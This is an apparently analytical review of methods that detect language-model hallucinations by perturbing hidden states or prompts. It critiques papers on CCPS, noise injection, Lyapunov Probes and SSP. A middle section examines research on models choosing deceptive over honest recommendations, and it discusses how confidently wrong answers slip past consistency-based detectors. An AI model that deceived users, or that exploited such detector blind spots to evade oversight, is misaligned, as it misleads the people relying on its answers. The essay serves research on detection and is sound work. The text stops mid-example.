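Nearly all of the gain in AUROC comes from multiple choice, where it averages about 9 points on both tests. On open-ended questions it averages less than 1 point, and CT beats CCPS on the two smaller models. One likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer is a single letter. In a written answer, the model may give "Sir" and "Henry" similar probabilities as the first token, so a small push changes the token even though either would lead to the same prime minister.

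CCPS improved calibration more consistently, with the lowest error in all twelve comparisons. The improvement also carried over to much harder questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered 68% of the multiple-choice training questions correctly but only 34% of MMLU-Pro, where the calibration error was still only 4.5%. The 55% figure slightly overstates the reduction because it counts only LitCab and CT as prior methods. Some simpler methods had lower calibration errors than either on Qwen2.5-32B, and including them brings the average reduction to about 51%. Those simpler methods, which include unperturbed probes, mostly had AUROCs close to chance.

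Khanmohammadi and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from individual features, to check the direction of the effect, because a classifier's AUROC does not show it. When a larger push was needed to change the token, this consistently raised the classifier's estimate that the answer was correct. A wide gap between the top two logits after a push also raised the estimate, while high entropy before any push lowered it. The effect therefore runs in the direction they hypothesized.

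### What the push measures

The case of two competing tokens shows what the size of the push means. Let a be the chosen token and b its only rival, with rows w_a and w_b in the output matrix. These rows are the tokens' output vectors. The logits are w_a·h and w_b·h, and the difference between them is the logit margin:

m = (w_a − w_b)·h

With only two tokens, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)(w_a − w_b), where p is the probability of a. After CCPS divides it by its length, the confidence term 1 − p disappears. What remains is the direction from w_a towards w_b:

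d = −(w_a − w_b) / ‖w_a − w_b‖

A push of length ε changes the margin to m − ε‖w_a − w_b‖. The tokens tie when this reaches zero, so the flip distance is

ε* = m / ‖w_a − w_b‖

A margin of 3 and a distance of 0.5 between the output vectors give a flip distance of 6. For example, if w_a = (0.3, 0.4), w_b = (0, 0) and h = (6, 3), the logits are 3 and 0. A push of length 6 in the direction d = (−0.6, −0.8) moves the state to (2.4, −1.8), where both logits are 0. CCPS uses only lengths of 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, so the change would first appear at 8. A random push in a space of 4,096 dimensions would typically need a length of about 384 to have the same effect, and half of all random pushes would widen the margin instead.

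The flip distance is thus the logit margin divided by the distance between the two tokens' output vectors, which is the same for a given pair of tokens whatever the question. With only two tokens, the margin also determines the probability of the chosen token, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is about 0.95 for a margin of 3. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar output vectors, so at the same margin, it takes a larger push to flip the answer to a similar token than to an unrelated one.

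A real vocabulary has many rival tokens, so the gradient points from w_a towards the probability-weighted average of all the output vectors. The most likely rivals therefore largely determine its direction. The flip distance no longer has such a simple formula, but it still depends only on the last hidden state and the fixed output matrix.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use the same formula without perturbing the state. They treat the choice of the next token as a classification problem and measure how far the state lies from the boundary where the model would choose another token. For a given alternative token, the margin divided by the distance between the two tokens' output vectors is a lower bound on the distance to that boundary. The true distance can be larger because the alternative must score higher than every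 other token, and the formula compares it only with the current top-scoring one.

They tested the score on the multiple-choice commonsense dataset CSQA with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They divided each distance by the length of the state and averaged over the tokens of the response. Wrong responses lay closer to the boundary. The score's AUROC was 68.6 with one rival per token, 69.2 with 1,000 rivals and 68.2 with the whole vocabulary, so the number of rivals hardly mattered. Perplexity, which depends only on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, had an AUROC of 63.2. The geometry therefore seems to add information beyond those probabilities, although a comparison with the plain logit margin would test the division by distance more directly.

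CCPS provides even less evidence about how far hidden states move, because the experimenter fixes the length of every push. The states behind true and false answers therefore move the same distance. The 75 features include the straight-line distance between the old and new states, but at each step this distance is the same for every token with a nonzero gradient. The useful variation is in how the logits respond. CCPS thus measures answer stability at the output matrix, and its results do not show whether truthful answers have larger displacements in the middle layers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest perturbing other layers as future work.

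### Noise inside the layers

*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, an earlier paper from Liu and colleagues' group, does disturb the layers before the last state. Its main case study uses Llama-2-7B-chat and the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. For each attempt at a question, the method draws one vector of random numbers between 0 and 0.07 and adds it to the activations inside the feed-forward networks of layers 20 to 32 at every token. The model then writes its reasoning and a final number.

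The model attempts each question ten times, with different noise each time. The detector ignores the reasoning and computes the entropy of the final numbers, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of attempts that gave each number. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, a split of seven to three has 0.61, and ten different answers have 2.30. High entropy counts as a sign that the most common answer is wrong.

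At a temperature of 0.5, adding the noise raised the AUROC from 71.56 to 76.14, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed about the same (23.6% without noise and 24.1% with it). A higher temperature also adds randomness, but raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 brought almost no further improvement, whereas adding noise at 0.8 did improve the AUROC.

The method improved the average AUROC in all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets. The gain averaged 4.6 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on CSQA and 1.1 on TriviaQA. The paper suggests that uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a written argument, and TriviaQA's short answers have no such steps. So the noise adds little to ordinary sampling on plain factual questions. Those small gains also depend on using validation data to choose the strength of the noise separately for each model and dataset.

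In the Bayesian theory behind the method, the noise represents uncertainty about the parameters, which exists because many slightly different models would fit the same training data. Most of these models should agree on an answer if the training data settle it, and they should disagree if the data leave it open. Adding noise to the activations roughly amounts to changing the bias terms in the feed-forward networks, so each noise vector stands for one alternative model. However, nobody can compute the true distribution of plausible parameters for a large model, so the paper substitutes a narrow uniform distribution around the existing ones. In practice, the method measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the network.

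The margin explains why this sensitivity makes answers vary across repeated attempts. Suppose that by the last layer the noise has changed the margin between two answers by a random amount, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The noise then changes an answer with a margin of 3 in about 7% of attempts, and one with a margin of 0.5 in about 40%. Liu and colleagues similarly describe noise injection as an indirect way to probe how close a state is to the decision boundary.

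Noise injection still tests more than CCPS does, because the layers after the noise can magnify or shrink it. Two answers with the same final margin may therefore not be equally easy to change. On GSM8K, entropy under noise alone and entropy under sampling alone had a correlation of 0.58, so the two measures overlap but are not interchangeable.

The paper also suggests that hidden activations may be a better place to look for stability than logits, because they represent meaning more abstractly. Its experiments do not test this, since they record only the final answers and not how far the hidden states move. Where the noise enters also seems to matter little, and the middle layers have no advantage. On CSQA, AUROC was 67.6 without noise, and 70.0, 69.7 and 69.1 with noise in the lower, middle and upper layers. The paper attributes these numbers to Llama-2-7B-chat, but its main table gives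 that model a score of 70.6 without noise and lists 67.6 and 69.1 for the 13-billion-parameter version, so it is unclear which model the comparison describes.

### An early test on the input

Users of commercial models often cannot access the hidden states, but they can perturb the question. *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy* (Kersting, Vedala and colleagues, 2024) does this by appending one to three random control characters, which do not print and have no meaning. The test repeats this ten times at a temperature of 0, converts each answer into an embedding with a separate model, and measures the angle between the average direction of the ten embeddings and the embedding of the original answer. The score γ is the sine of that angle, so it is 0 if the answer never changes.

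The name comes from harmonic functions, whose value at any point equals their average over a sphere around it. A steep straight line has this property because the changes on either side cancel out. Kersting and colleagues therefore intend γ to measure only erratic changes, not ordinary sensitivity such as the way the answer to a sum depends on the numbers in it.

Four annotators rated answers from ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on a scale from 0 to 5. They rated 100 answers per model on each of three question sets, covering trivia, programming and common misconceptions. In 23 of the 30 combinations of model and question set, answers with γ below 0.05 had a higher average rating than the model's answers as a whole. The difference was usually less than half a point, and in some combinations it was well within the margin of error.

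Some individual examples showed the opposite pattern. Asked what Martin Cooper is doing now, GPT-4 gave differently worded but acceptable answers, with a γ of 0.268. When asked to solve an equation with no definite solution, it gave wrong answers with a lower γ of 0.151. A change of wording moves the embedding even if the facts stay the same. Answer entropy avoids this problem by counting only final numbers or groups of equivalent answers.

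### Errors that survive the disturbance

A more serious counterexample was a question to ChatGPT about a former mayor and billionaire businessman named Bill. The correct surname is Haslam, but ChatGPT answered "Gates" with and without the control characters, so γ was 0. Kersting and colleagues blame the training data, where Bill Gates appears far more often. They accept that a stable answer shows agreement with the training data, and rely on the hope that enough varied data will converge on the truth.

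The same thing can happen with noise in the layers. In the example with normally distributed noise, a false answer with a margin of 3 changes in 7% of attempts, the same rate as for a true answer with that margin. The spread of answers measures how strongly the model favors one answer over the alternatives. This is useful evidence as long as the model favors most of its false answers only weakly, but it can't distinguish a strongly favored false answer from a strongly favored true one.

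*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how much this matters for ordinary sampling by testing semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, on four models and two datasets. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 when the wrong answers varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 when the model repeated the same wrong answer every time. It can fall below 0.5 because repeated errors have almost no entropy by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the errors can look more reliable than the correct answers.

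Noise may change some wrong answers that persist under resampling, which could account for part of the improvement on GSM8K. Stronger noise would change more of them, but it would also start to change correct answers with the same margin.

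## The view that knowledge and honesty occupy stable regions

Another, geometric version of the stability view divides the space of possible hidden states at a layer into regions. A small perturbation well inside a region barely changes the output, but near a border it can change the output completely. If a model's knowledge lies well inside these regions and its errors lie near the borders, a detector could flag errors by checking how close the hidden state is to a border.

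### Regions where the output barely changes

Stable regions exist in language models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the final token's state after the first layer for each of two prompts, giving states A and B. They replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, ran the remaining layers and measured how far the last hidden state moved. When one prompt ended in "the street was very" and the other in "the street was in", the distance stayed low at first, jumped sharply and then levelled off. When the prompts differed only in "mist" and "dust", the distance grew almost in a straight line, which they take as a sign that both states lie in the same region. The jumps became sharper with training and with model size, and models with random weights had none.

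*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) calls the flat stretches activation plateaus. The experiments perturb a state by rotating it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. Plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement, which suggests that the layers in between dampen small disturbances. The experiments therefore perturb layer 2 and measure the effect at the second-to-last layer.

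Neither study tests whether the model's answers are true. Janiak and colleagues found regions in which states lead to similar predictions of the next token. A model's state could be deep inside such a region while the model confidently predicts the wrong prime minister.

### Lyapunov stability and three kinds of region

Luan and colleagues add the claim about truth in their work on Lyapunov Probes, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. The probes are named after Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician who studied the stability of motion. An equilibrium is a state that a system does not leave on its own. It is stable if the system stays close to it after any small enough push, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. For example, a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a push, but one balanced on an upturned bowl rolls away.

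Lyapunov's method can prove stability without calculating the whole motion. It uses a function V that is lowest at the equilibrium and falls as the system moves. Suppose a rule halves a number x at every step, so 0 is an equilibrium, and let V = x². Starting from x = 2, V falls from 4 to 1 to 0.25. Because V falls at every step from any nonzero starting point, x must approach 0. If the rule doubles x instead, V rises from 4 to 16, and the equilibrium is unstable.

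Luan and colleagues treat each layer of a language model as one step of such a system and propose three kinds of region:

- In the stable known region, the model answers correctly, and any sufficiently small push changes its output by less than a small amount ε.
- In the stable unknown region, the output is equally insensitive to a small push, but the model consistently replies that it doesn't know.
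- In the unstable boundary between them, a small push can change the response abruptly, and hallucinations are most likely.

The scheme does not account for falsehoods that the model has learned firmly. ChatGPT's stable but wrong answer about the mayor, for example, was neither knowledge nor an admission of ignorance.

### How Lyapunov Probes work

The probe takes the hidden states of an early, a middle and a late layer, along with the displacement δ, which represents the perturbation's strength. According to the paper's description, the probe receives the original states, so the perturbation enters only through δ. A small transformer combines the three layers, a two-layer network extracts features, and a three-layer classifier turns them into a confidence V(h, δ) between 0 and 1.

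The training loss has two terms, with a weight λ on the second:

L = L_BCE + λ L_Lyapunov

L_BCE is the binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier. It uses only the confidence without a perturbation, V₀ = V(h, 0), and a label y that is 1 if the model can answer correctly and 0 if it can't:

L_BCE = −[y log V₀ + (1 − y) log(1 − V₀)]

A confidence of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the model's answer is correct and 1.61 if it is wrong. The Lyapunov term is the average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ), where ∂V/∂δ is the slope of the confidence as the perturbation δ grows. If the confidence rises from 0.60 to 0.62 while δ goes from 0.1 to 0.2, the slope and the penalty are both 0.2. If the confidence falls or stays level, the penalty is zero.

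In the first stage, Luan and colleagues train with only the cross-entropy loss. In the second, they add the Lyapunov term and gradually increase λ. They pair each input with a series of increasingly strong perturbations.

### Why the fall in confidence proves little

The label y does not appear in the Lyapunov term. The term penalises rising confidence equally for true and false answers, so the training imposes the pattern whether or not true answers are more stable. A probe could satisfy it with the formula

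V(h, δ) = σ(g(h) − cδ)

where g(h) is the score of any ordinary probe, c is a positive constant and σ is the function that converts a score into a probability. This confidence falls as δ grows for every hidden state of every language model, even one whose false answers are the more stable.

The condition also differs from Lyapunov's because his method compares V before and after the system moves, while the probe's loss compares confidence at different distances from the same starting state. Confidence that falls with distance therefore does not establish stability in Lyapunov's sense. In the example where the rule doubles x, the function 1 − x² falls with distance from 0 even though 0 is unstable.

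Luan and colleagues measured how confidence changes as δ rises from 0 to 1. Their probe's average confidence fell smoothly from 0.80 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.69 to 0.48 for Llama-3-8B, while that of ordinary probes fluctuated. They interpret the contrast as evidence that their probe captures stability, but it could equally show that the loss had its intended effect. The averages combine true and false answers. Separating them would not show which explanation is right, because the formula above already makes confidence fall by different amounts depending on its starting value. With c = 1, a confidence of 0.8 drops by 0.20 when δ goes from 0 to 1, and a confidence of 0.2 drops by only 0.12.

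The paper also removes parts of the method one at a time and reports the area under the precision-recall curve on TriviaQA:

| Version of the probe | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 83.09 | 86.46 | 79.47 | 65.52 |
| Without perturbed data | 82.41 | 82.35 | 79.92 | 65.65 |
| Without two-stage training | 82.00 | 84.80 | 80.58 | 64.27 |
| With a single layer | 77.34 | 82.16 | 77.59 | 60.50 |
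| Without the Lyapunov term | 78.13 | 82.86 | 74.19 | 62.48 |

According to the paper's text, removing the perturbed data lowers the score by 2 to 4 points, but in the table the score falls by 4.1 points for Llama-3-8B and 0.7 for Llama-2-7B, and rises slightly for the other two models. Removing the Lyapunov term lowers the score more, by 3.0 to 5.3 points. The term may help by restricting the probe in a way that reduces overfitting. If the benefit came from information about how the model responds to disturbance, removing the perturbed data should lower the score just as much.

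A transfer test by Luan and colleagues has a similar gap. They trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on CoQA, a dataset of conversations, and PopQA, a set of questions about entities. The probes scored 5 to 21 points lower than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers conclude that the instability at the edge of a model's knowledge follows a consistent pattern across subjects. However, they did not transfer an ordinary probe for comparison, so their probes could have transferred by using other information in the hidden states.

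A direct test would apply equally strong perturbations to the hidden states that produce true and false answers and compare how much the output changes. The size of that change defines the stable regions, but the experiments instead report the probe's confidence and classification performance. Although the full method outscores an ordinary probe in most comparisons, the claim that true answers occupy more stable regions remains a hypothesis.

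### Honest and deceptive recommendations

*Think Before You Lie*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and two universities, compares how often honest and deceptive answers change. The researchers give a model a moral dilemma with two options, labelled A and B, one honest and the other deceptive. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The user can correct the manager or accept the praise, and honesty would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The dilemmas come from a new dataset, DoubleBind, and an existing one, DailyDilemmas, to which the researchers added similar costs.

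The experiments covered Gemma-3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen-3 models with 4 and 30 billion, and Olmo-3-7B. When the models had to choose immediately, the honest option was more probable in about 80% of cases. Reasoning before the choice made honesty more likely, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. But the text of the reasoning did not fully explain the decision. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, was given Gemma-3-27B's reasoning up to the point where it revealed the choice. It predicted honest recommendations with about 97% accuracy and deceptive ones with about 53%, close to chance.

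This led the researchers to look for an explanation in the stability of the answers. They disturbed the models in three ways:

- They paraphrased each dilemma, changing words, punctuation and the order of the options.
- They sampled five reasoning traces for each dilemma at a temperature of 1 and compared the first recommendation with the other four.
- They added Gaussian noise to one layer at every step of the reasoning, with a size equal to 2% of the length of the last token's embedding.

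In all three tests, deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers call deception metastable, meaning that it persists if undisturbed but changes after a small disturbance. They propose that honesty occupies a large region of the answer space and deception occupies smaller ones, so a model that reasons for longer tends to drift into honesty. Adding noise only once, just before an immediate choice, usually had no significant effect. They suggest that noise has to build up over many steps to dislodge a deceptive answer. Alternatively, the noise may just change the reasoning text, much as resampling does.

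All of these results concern whether models recommend honesty rather than the truth of their own answers. A model can reliably advise the user to give the teammate credit while getting many facts wrong. DoubleBind also contains factual questions with a threat attached. In one, the user asks whether New York City is in the United States and threatens to cut a hospital's power if the model answers "yes". Flip rates for these factual questions would be more relevant to truthfulness.

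### A base-rate explanation

The difference in flip rates might only reflect how common each answer is. Suppose a model recommends honesty with probability 0.8 in every dilemma, and each reasoning trace is an independent draw. In 1,000 dilemmas, the first trace recommends honesty in about 800 and deception in about 200. A second trace reverses about 160 of the honest recommendations (20%) and about 160 of the deceptive ones (80%). Deceptive answers flip at four times the rate of honest ones, although the example assumes no special geometry.

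The two counts match because both traces come from the same distribution, so an honest answer followed by a deceptive one is as likely as the opposite order. This remains true if some dilemmas produce honesty more often than others. If half of them always produce honesty and the other half produce it 60% of the time, the overall share is still 80%. The flip rates are then 60% for deceptive answers and 15% for honest ones, again four to one. Under resampling, the ratio of the deceptive flip rate to the honest flip rate always equals the ratio of honest to deceptive answers, whatever the shape of the model's answer space, so resampling cannot reveal any further asymmetry. The same argument applies to paraphrases if the baseline wording is chosen arbitrarily from equivalent ones.

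Adding noise is a better test because it allows a comparison between two different conditions, so the overall share of honest answers can change. That share rises from 80% only if deceptive answers flip more than four times as often as honest ones, and from 90% only if they flip more than nine times as often. *Think Before You Lie* compares the two flip rates with each other but not with these thresholds.

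Even a result above the threshold could have an ordinary explanation. Suppose the model's margin in favour of honesty varies across dilemmas along a bell curve, with 80% of the curve on the honest side. The deceptive answers then come from the tail on the other side of the border, and on average they lie less than half as far from it as the honest answers do. Small pushes of equal size in both directions would flip a larger share of the deceptive answers than of the honest ones, even if the space itself had no asymmetry between honesty and deception.

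The researchers argue against an explanation based on the dilemmas, because the dilemmas in which reasoning turned deception into honesty overlapped little between models. The average Jaccard index, which is the number of dilemmas in both models' lists divided by the number in either list, was 0.17. This low overlap suggests that no common set of dilemmas is responsible, but a dilemma can be a close call for one model and an easy choice for another.

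### Evidence from segment lengths

*Think Before You Lie* tests the geometric explanation more directly by asking the model for an immediate choice after each sentence of its reasoning. Consecutive sentences that yield the same choice form a segment. The main analysis used Gemma-3-4B on DailyDilemmas and included only traces in which reasoning changed the original choice. Changes toward honesty and toward deception were equally represented, so honest final answers were no more common than deceptive ones.

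Honest segments were still longer, and traces that ended in deception changed direction more often and took longer to settle. These differences cannot be explained simply by more traces ending in honesty. However, the balancing does not remove a preference for honesty within a trace. Honest and deceptive segments alternate, so there are nearly equal numbers of each, and longer honest segments are equivalent to the choice being honest at more sentences. For example, if each sentence has a 5% chance of ending an honest segment and a 20% chance of ending a deceptive one, the segments last 20 and 5 sentences on average, and the choice is honest about 80% of the time.

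An appendix compares segments of the option that the model eventually rejected. These segments were short, and the honest and deceptive ones did not differ significantly in length. The researchers conclude that any answer the model goes on to reject is unstable and that deception's particular fragility is a separate effect. But if deception were fragile in itself, one would expect the rejected deceptive segments to be shorter than the rejected honest ones.

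### Evidence from interpolation

The other test checks for gaps between hidden states. The researchers paired reasoning traces from different dilemmas that led to the same kind of recommendation and the same letter, and took the last-layer states just before that letter. They moved from one state to the other along an arc and recorded the letter's probability. A path survives if the probability stays above 0.5. The table also gives the cosine similarity of the paired states and, in the last column, survival after the researchers added noise scaled to the states' length. Each cell gives the honest result first, then the deceptive one.

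| Model | Similarity of paired states | Surviving paths | Surviving paths with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.94 / 0.88 | 100% / 83.9% | 99.5% / 83.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.96 / 0.87 | 100% / 49.7% | 87.4% / 38.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.95 / 0.94 | 100% / 100% | 99.7% / 98.7% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.99 / 0.99 | 100% / 100% | 89.6% / 85.4% |

Gemma-3-12B and Olmo-3-7B show a clear difference, while the two 4-billion-parameter models show almost no difference at this level of noise. *Think Before You Lie* attributes the lost paths to holes in the deceptive regions, or to deception forming separate islands.

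Holes are hard to reconcile with the mathematics of the last layer. If an interpolated state goes straight to normalisation and the output matrix, the letter's logit margin over a rival changes linearly along the straight line between two normalised states. The letter's probability exceeds 0.5 only if the sum of e^(−margin) over all its rivals is below 1. This sum is a convex function of the state, so if it is below 1 at both ends, it is below 1 everywhere between them. An arc between the same ends lies outside the straight line, which only enlarges the positive margins. Without noise, the probability can therefore fall below 0.5 along a path only if it is already that low at one end. In that case, the lost paths show that some deceptive recommendations were less confident from the start, as one would expect of close calls.

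The cosine similarities are also ambiguous. Pairs of honest states in Gemma-3-12B have a similarity of 0.94 (an angle of about 20 degrees), and pairs of deceptive states have 0.88 (about 28 degrees), so the deceptive states are more spread out. This fits several small, separate regions but not a single narrow one. In a plot of the same model's states at an intermediate layer, however, the honest states appear more spread out than the deceptive ones. The paired states also come from different dilemmas, so the similarity partly depends on how varied the dilemmas in each group are.

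Together, the two tests support a real difference between honest and deceptive recommendations in some models, but they don't rule out the base-rate explanation. Neither test compares honest and deceptive answers with the same margin, which would be necessary to show that deception itself makes an answer easier to dislodge.

### Hallucination as the stable region

Other researchers use similar geometry to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) average a model's hidden states over 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "Hello", to find a default state for each layer. They define a hallucination basin as a ball around this state in which the output no longer depends on the question. If each layer multiplies the distance from the default state by 0.8, only about 11% of the distance remains after ten layers, so a state that enters the basin cannot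 get out. This trapping follows mathematically from the assumption that the layers shrink the distance. The separation between factual and hallucinated states varied with the task, and was clearer for questions with a single answer than for summaries and common misconceptions. For misconceptions, they describe several wrong answers as competing attractors, each with high confidence. Their account therefore includes firmly learned errors, which the scheme of Luan and colleagues leaves out.

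Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tests this view by transplanting hidden states between runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts, and 27 of the prompts produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. For example, when asked for the capital of Myanmar, the model sometimes correctly answered Naypyidaw but more often answered Yangon. For eight of these 27 prompts, Akarlar replaced one hidden state early in a run with the corresponding state from a run with the opposite outcome. At the layer where each type of replacement worked most often, states from hallucinated runs corrupted 87.5% of correct runs, while states from correct runs repaired only 33.3% of hallucinated ones. Akarlar concludes that hallucination is a stable basin and that correct runs are only metastable.

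The study compares both percentages with 10.4%, the share of correct answers when the model tries again. This is a suitable baseline for repairs, but corruption should be compared with how often correct runs go wrong without a transplant, which the study does not report. Even without a transplant, about 55% of completions across the 27 prompts were hallucinated and 32% were correct. The measurements are also noisy. Each condition had only 24 trials, and a single-step transplant at layer 20 corrupted 87.5% of runs in one part of the study and 58.3% in another.

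Honesty was the more common answer to the dilemmas, hallucination was the more common outcome in Akarlar's prompts, and both appeared stable. These results fit a simple rule that the more common outcome is harder to change. Researchers could test this by raising the penalty for honesty in each *Think Before You Lie* dilemma until the model chose each option half the time, and then adding noise. If deceptive answers still flipped more often, the reason could not be that they were less common.

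## The view that truthful answers shift more

A correct answer depends on the question. If a model has learned that Campbell-Bannerman followed Balfour as Prime Minister, its answer comes from that link between the two men, whereas a guess could be any famous politician of the period. Luo and colleagues infer that disturbing the input should move the hidden states behind a truthful answer more than those behind a hallucination. They cite three works on editing models and a survey of attacks and defences in support. They build SSP on this expectation and train it with labelled answers, so its success does not by itself show that the expectation was right.

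### From confidence to hidden states

The argument begins with P(True), which Luo and colleagues call self-evaluation. The evaluation prompt T, "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False The proposed answer is", follows the question Q and the answer A. They then insert a noise sentence N between the answer and the evaluation prompt and define the gap

ΔP = |P(True | Q, A, T) − P(True | Q, A, N, T)|

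They give two reasons for using a gap. First, a bias that raises both probabilities by the same amount cancels out in the subtraction. Second, the gap should be larger for truthful answers, because the model starts out confident in them and the noise may obscure the evidence for that confidence. A hallucination has little evidence behind it, so noise should reduce the model's confidence less. For example, confidence might fall from 0.90 to 0.60 for a truthful answer, but only from 0.30 to 0.25 for a false one.

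This argument holds only if false answers start with very low confidence or the noise has a stronger effect on true ones. Suppose the noise lowers the logit of "True" by 1 relative to "False" for every answer. A confidence of 0.95 then falls by 0.08 to 0.87, while a confidence of 0.05 falls by only 0.03 to 0.02, which fits the argument. But a confidence of 0.50 falls by 0.23 to 0.27, so confidence changes most for answers the model is unsure about. For a false answer with a confidence of 0.95, it changes exactly as much as for a true answer with the same confidence. Luo and colleagues describe the confidence in hallucinations as "low or unstable", but an unstable confidence would presumably change more under noise.

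The study's baseline results raise a further doubt. Without noise, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 53.18 for Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and between 51.21 and 58.97 for Qwen2.5-7B on all four datasets. In those cases, the models started out about as confident in false answers as in true ones.

The last step of the argument replaces the two probabilities with the hidden states from which the model computes them. Luo and colleagues treat this as a natural extension, since both gaps measure a change under perturbation. But the reasoning about room to fall depends on the fact that a probability near zero can hardly drop further. Hidden states have no such lower limit and can turn in any direction, however confident the model is.

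### The algorithm step by step

SSP processes each question and answer as follows:

1. The language model writes a noise sentence. An instruction asks for one short stylistic sentence that could follow the answer without changing its meaning.
2. A small network with two layers, the prompt generator M, adjusts the embeddings of that sentence. It receives h, an embedding of the question, answer and evaluation prompt, and adds its output M(h) to the embeddings of N.
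3. The language model reads the text twice, once as Q, A, T and once as Q, A, N, T. Both times SSP takes the final token's hidden state at a middle layer, where Luo and colleagues found that the method worked best.
4. An encoder, a network with three layers, converts the two states into vectors z and z̃.
5. The score is the displacement 1 − cos(z, z̃). A high score counts as a sign that the answer is truthful.

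The noise sentences have little to do with the facts. In one TruthfulQA example from Luo and colleagues, the model correctly names Eostre as the goddess connected with the word "Easter", and the noise sentence is "As the seasons unfold." In another, the model falsely claims that an earthworm cut in half regenerates into two worms, and the noise sentence is the unfinished "As the moon glows with an otherworldly." Once M has adjusted the embeddings, they need not correspond to any words. The instruction applies only when the model writes the sentence, and nothing in the later training preserves the meaning.

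The evaluation prompt T comes after the noise N, so the final token belongs to T. SSP measures a change in the model's state just before it judges the answer, not in the states that produced the answer. The noise also puts more distance between the answer and the evaluation prompt, which could shift the final state even if the words in the noise had no effect.

Training adjusts M and the encoder and leaves the language model alone. The loss for a truthful answer is

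max(0, cos(z, z̃) − 0.3)

and the loss for a hallucination is

max(0, 0.7 − cos(z, z̃))

Suppose that early in training the truthful Easter answer has a cosine of 0.8 and the false earthworm answer has one of 0.5. The truthful answer's loss is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the false answer's loss is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If training succeeds, it lowers the truthful answer's cosine to 0.3, a displacement of 0.7, and raises the false answer's cosine to 0.7, a displacement of 0.3. The truthful answer therefore starts with the smaller displacement (0.2 against 0.5) and ends with the larger one. The loss is zero when truthful states turn by at least about 73 degrees and false ones by at most about 46.

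### Results on four datasets

Luo and colleagues tested SSP on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each dataset, they trained on 100 labelled question-answer pairs for 40 passes through the data. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA provide only a question, while CoQA and TydiQA-GP also provide a passage that contains the answer. The table compares SSP with self-evaluation, its starting point, by AUROC in percent.

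| Dataset | Llama-3-8B, self-evaluation | Llama-3-8B, SSP | Qwen2.5-7B, self-evaluation | Qwen2.5-7B, SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 53.18 | 73.43 | 51.21 | 72.03 |
| TriviaQA | 77.06 | 79.07 | 58.97 | 74.01 |
| CoQA | 62.30 | 75.02 | 52.13 | 72.43 |
| TydiQA-GP | 76.69 | 73.98 | 55.61 | 72.40 |
| Average | 67.31 | 75.38 | 54.48 | 72.72 |

SSP had the highest average of 13 methods on both models, and the highest score in five of the eight individual comparisons. SelfCheckGPT, which needs no labels, did better on CoQA with both models. It samples further answers and checks whether they agree with the first. With Llama-3-8B on TydiQA-GP, SSP also did worse than plain self-evaluation, the simple question that its trained system was built on.

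The results hardly depended on the labelling method. With ROUGE-L in place of DeepSeek-V3, SSP averaged 74.94 on Llama-3-8B and 72.48 on Qwen2.5-7B, and with BLEURT it averaged 74.30 and 72.17. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3-8B, the AUROC fell from 73.43 with 100 labelled training pairs to 72.13 with 300, then rose to 77.18 with 512.

SSP got these scores on answers that were not in its training data, so memorisation cannot explain its success. The inputs or hidden states must therefore contain some information related to truth, but that information may not lie in how far the states move.

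### How training could produce the direction

Luo and colleagues' central claim is only that "there exist some noise prompts" for which the truthful answer's gap is larger than the hallucination's. For a single pair of answers this is close to trivial, because among the countless possible sentences one could probably find some that move the true answer more and others that move the false answer more. The detector's rationale needs something like the much stronger claim that most disturbances, or one particular disturbance, move true answers more across thousands of questions.

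The formula also compares a true and a false answer to the same question under the same noise, whereas SSP's data has only one answer per question, and each answer gets its own noise sentence. The model writes this sentence after seeing the answer, and the generator then changes it by an amount that also depends on the answer. The generator could therefore learn to perturb truthful-looking answers more strongly. A word such as "No" might be enough of a cue, because truthful answers in TruthfulQA often deny a misconception, as in "No, reindeer are not capable of flight". A larger displacement would then reflect a stronger perturbation and would not show which states are more sensitive.

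The encoder can produce the same result even if every push is equal. Suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false, and the second is 0 before the noise and 1 after it. A truthful state moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and a false one from (−1, 0) to (−1, 1). Both have a cosine of 0.71 and a displacement of 0.29. Now let the encoder turn a state (t, n) into

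(1, 4 × max(0, t + n − 1))

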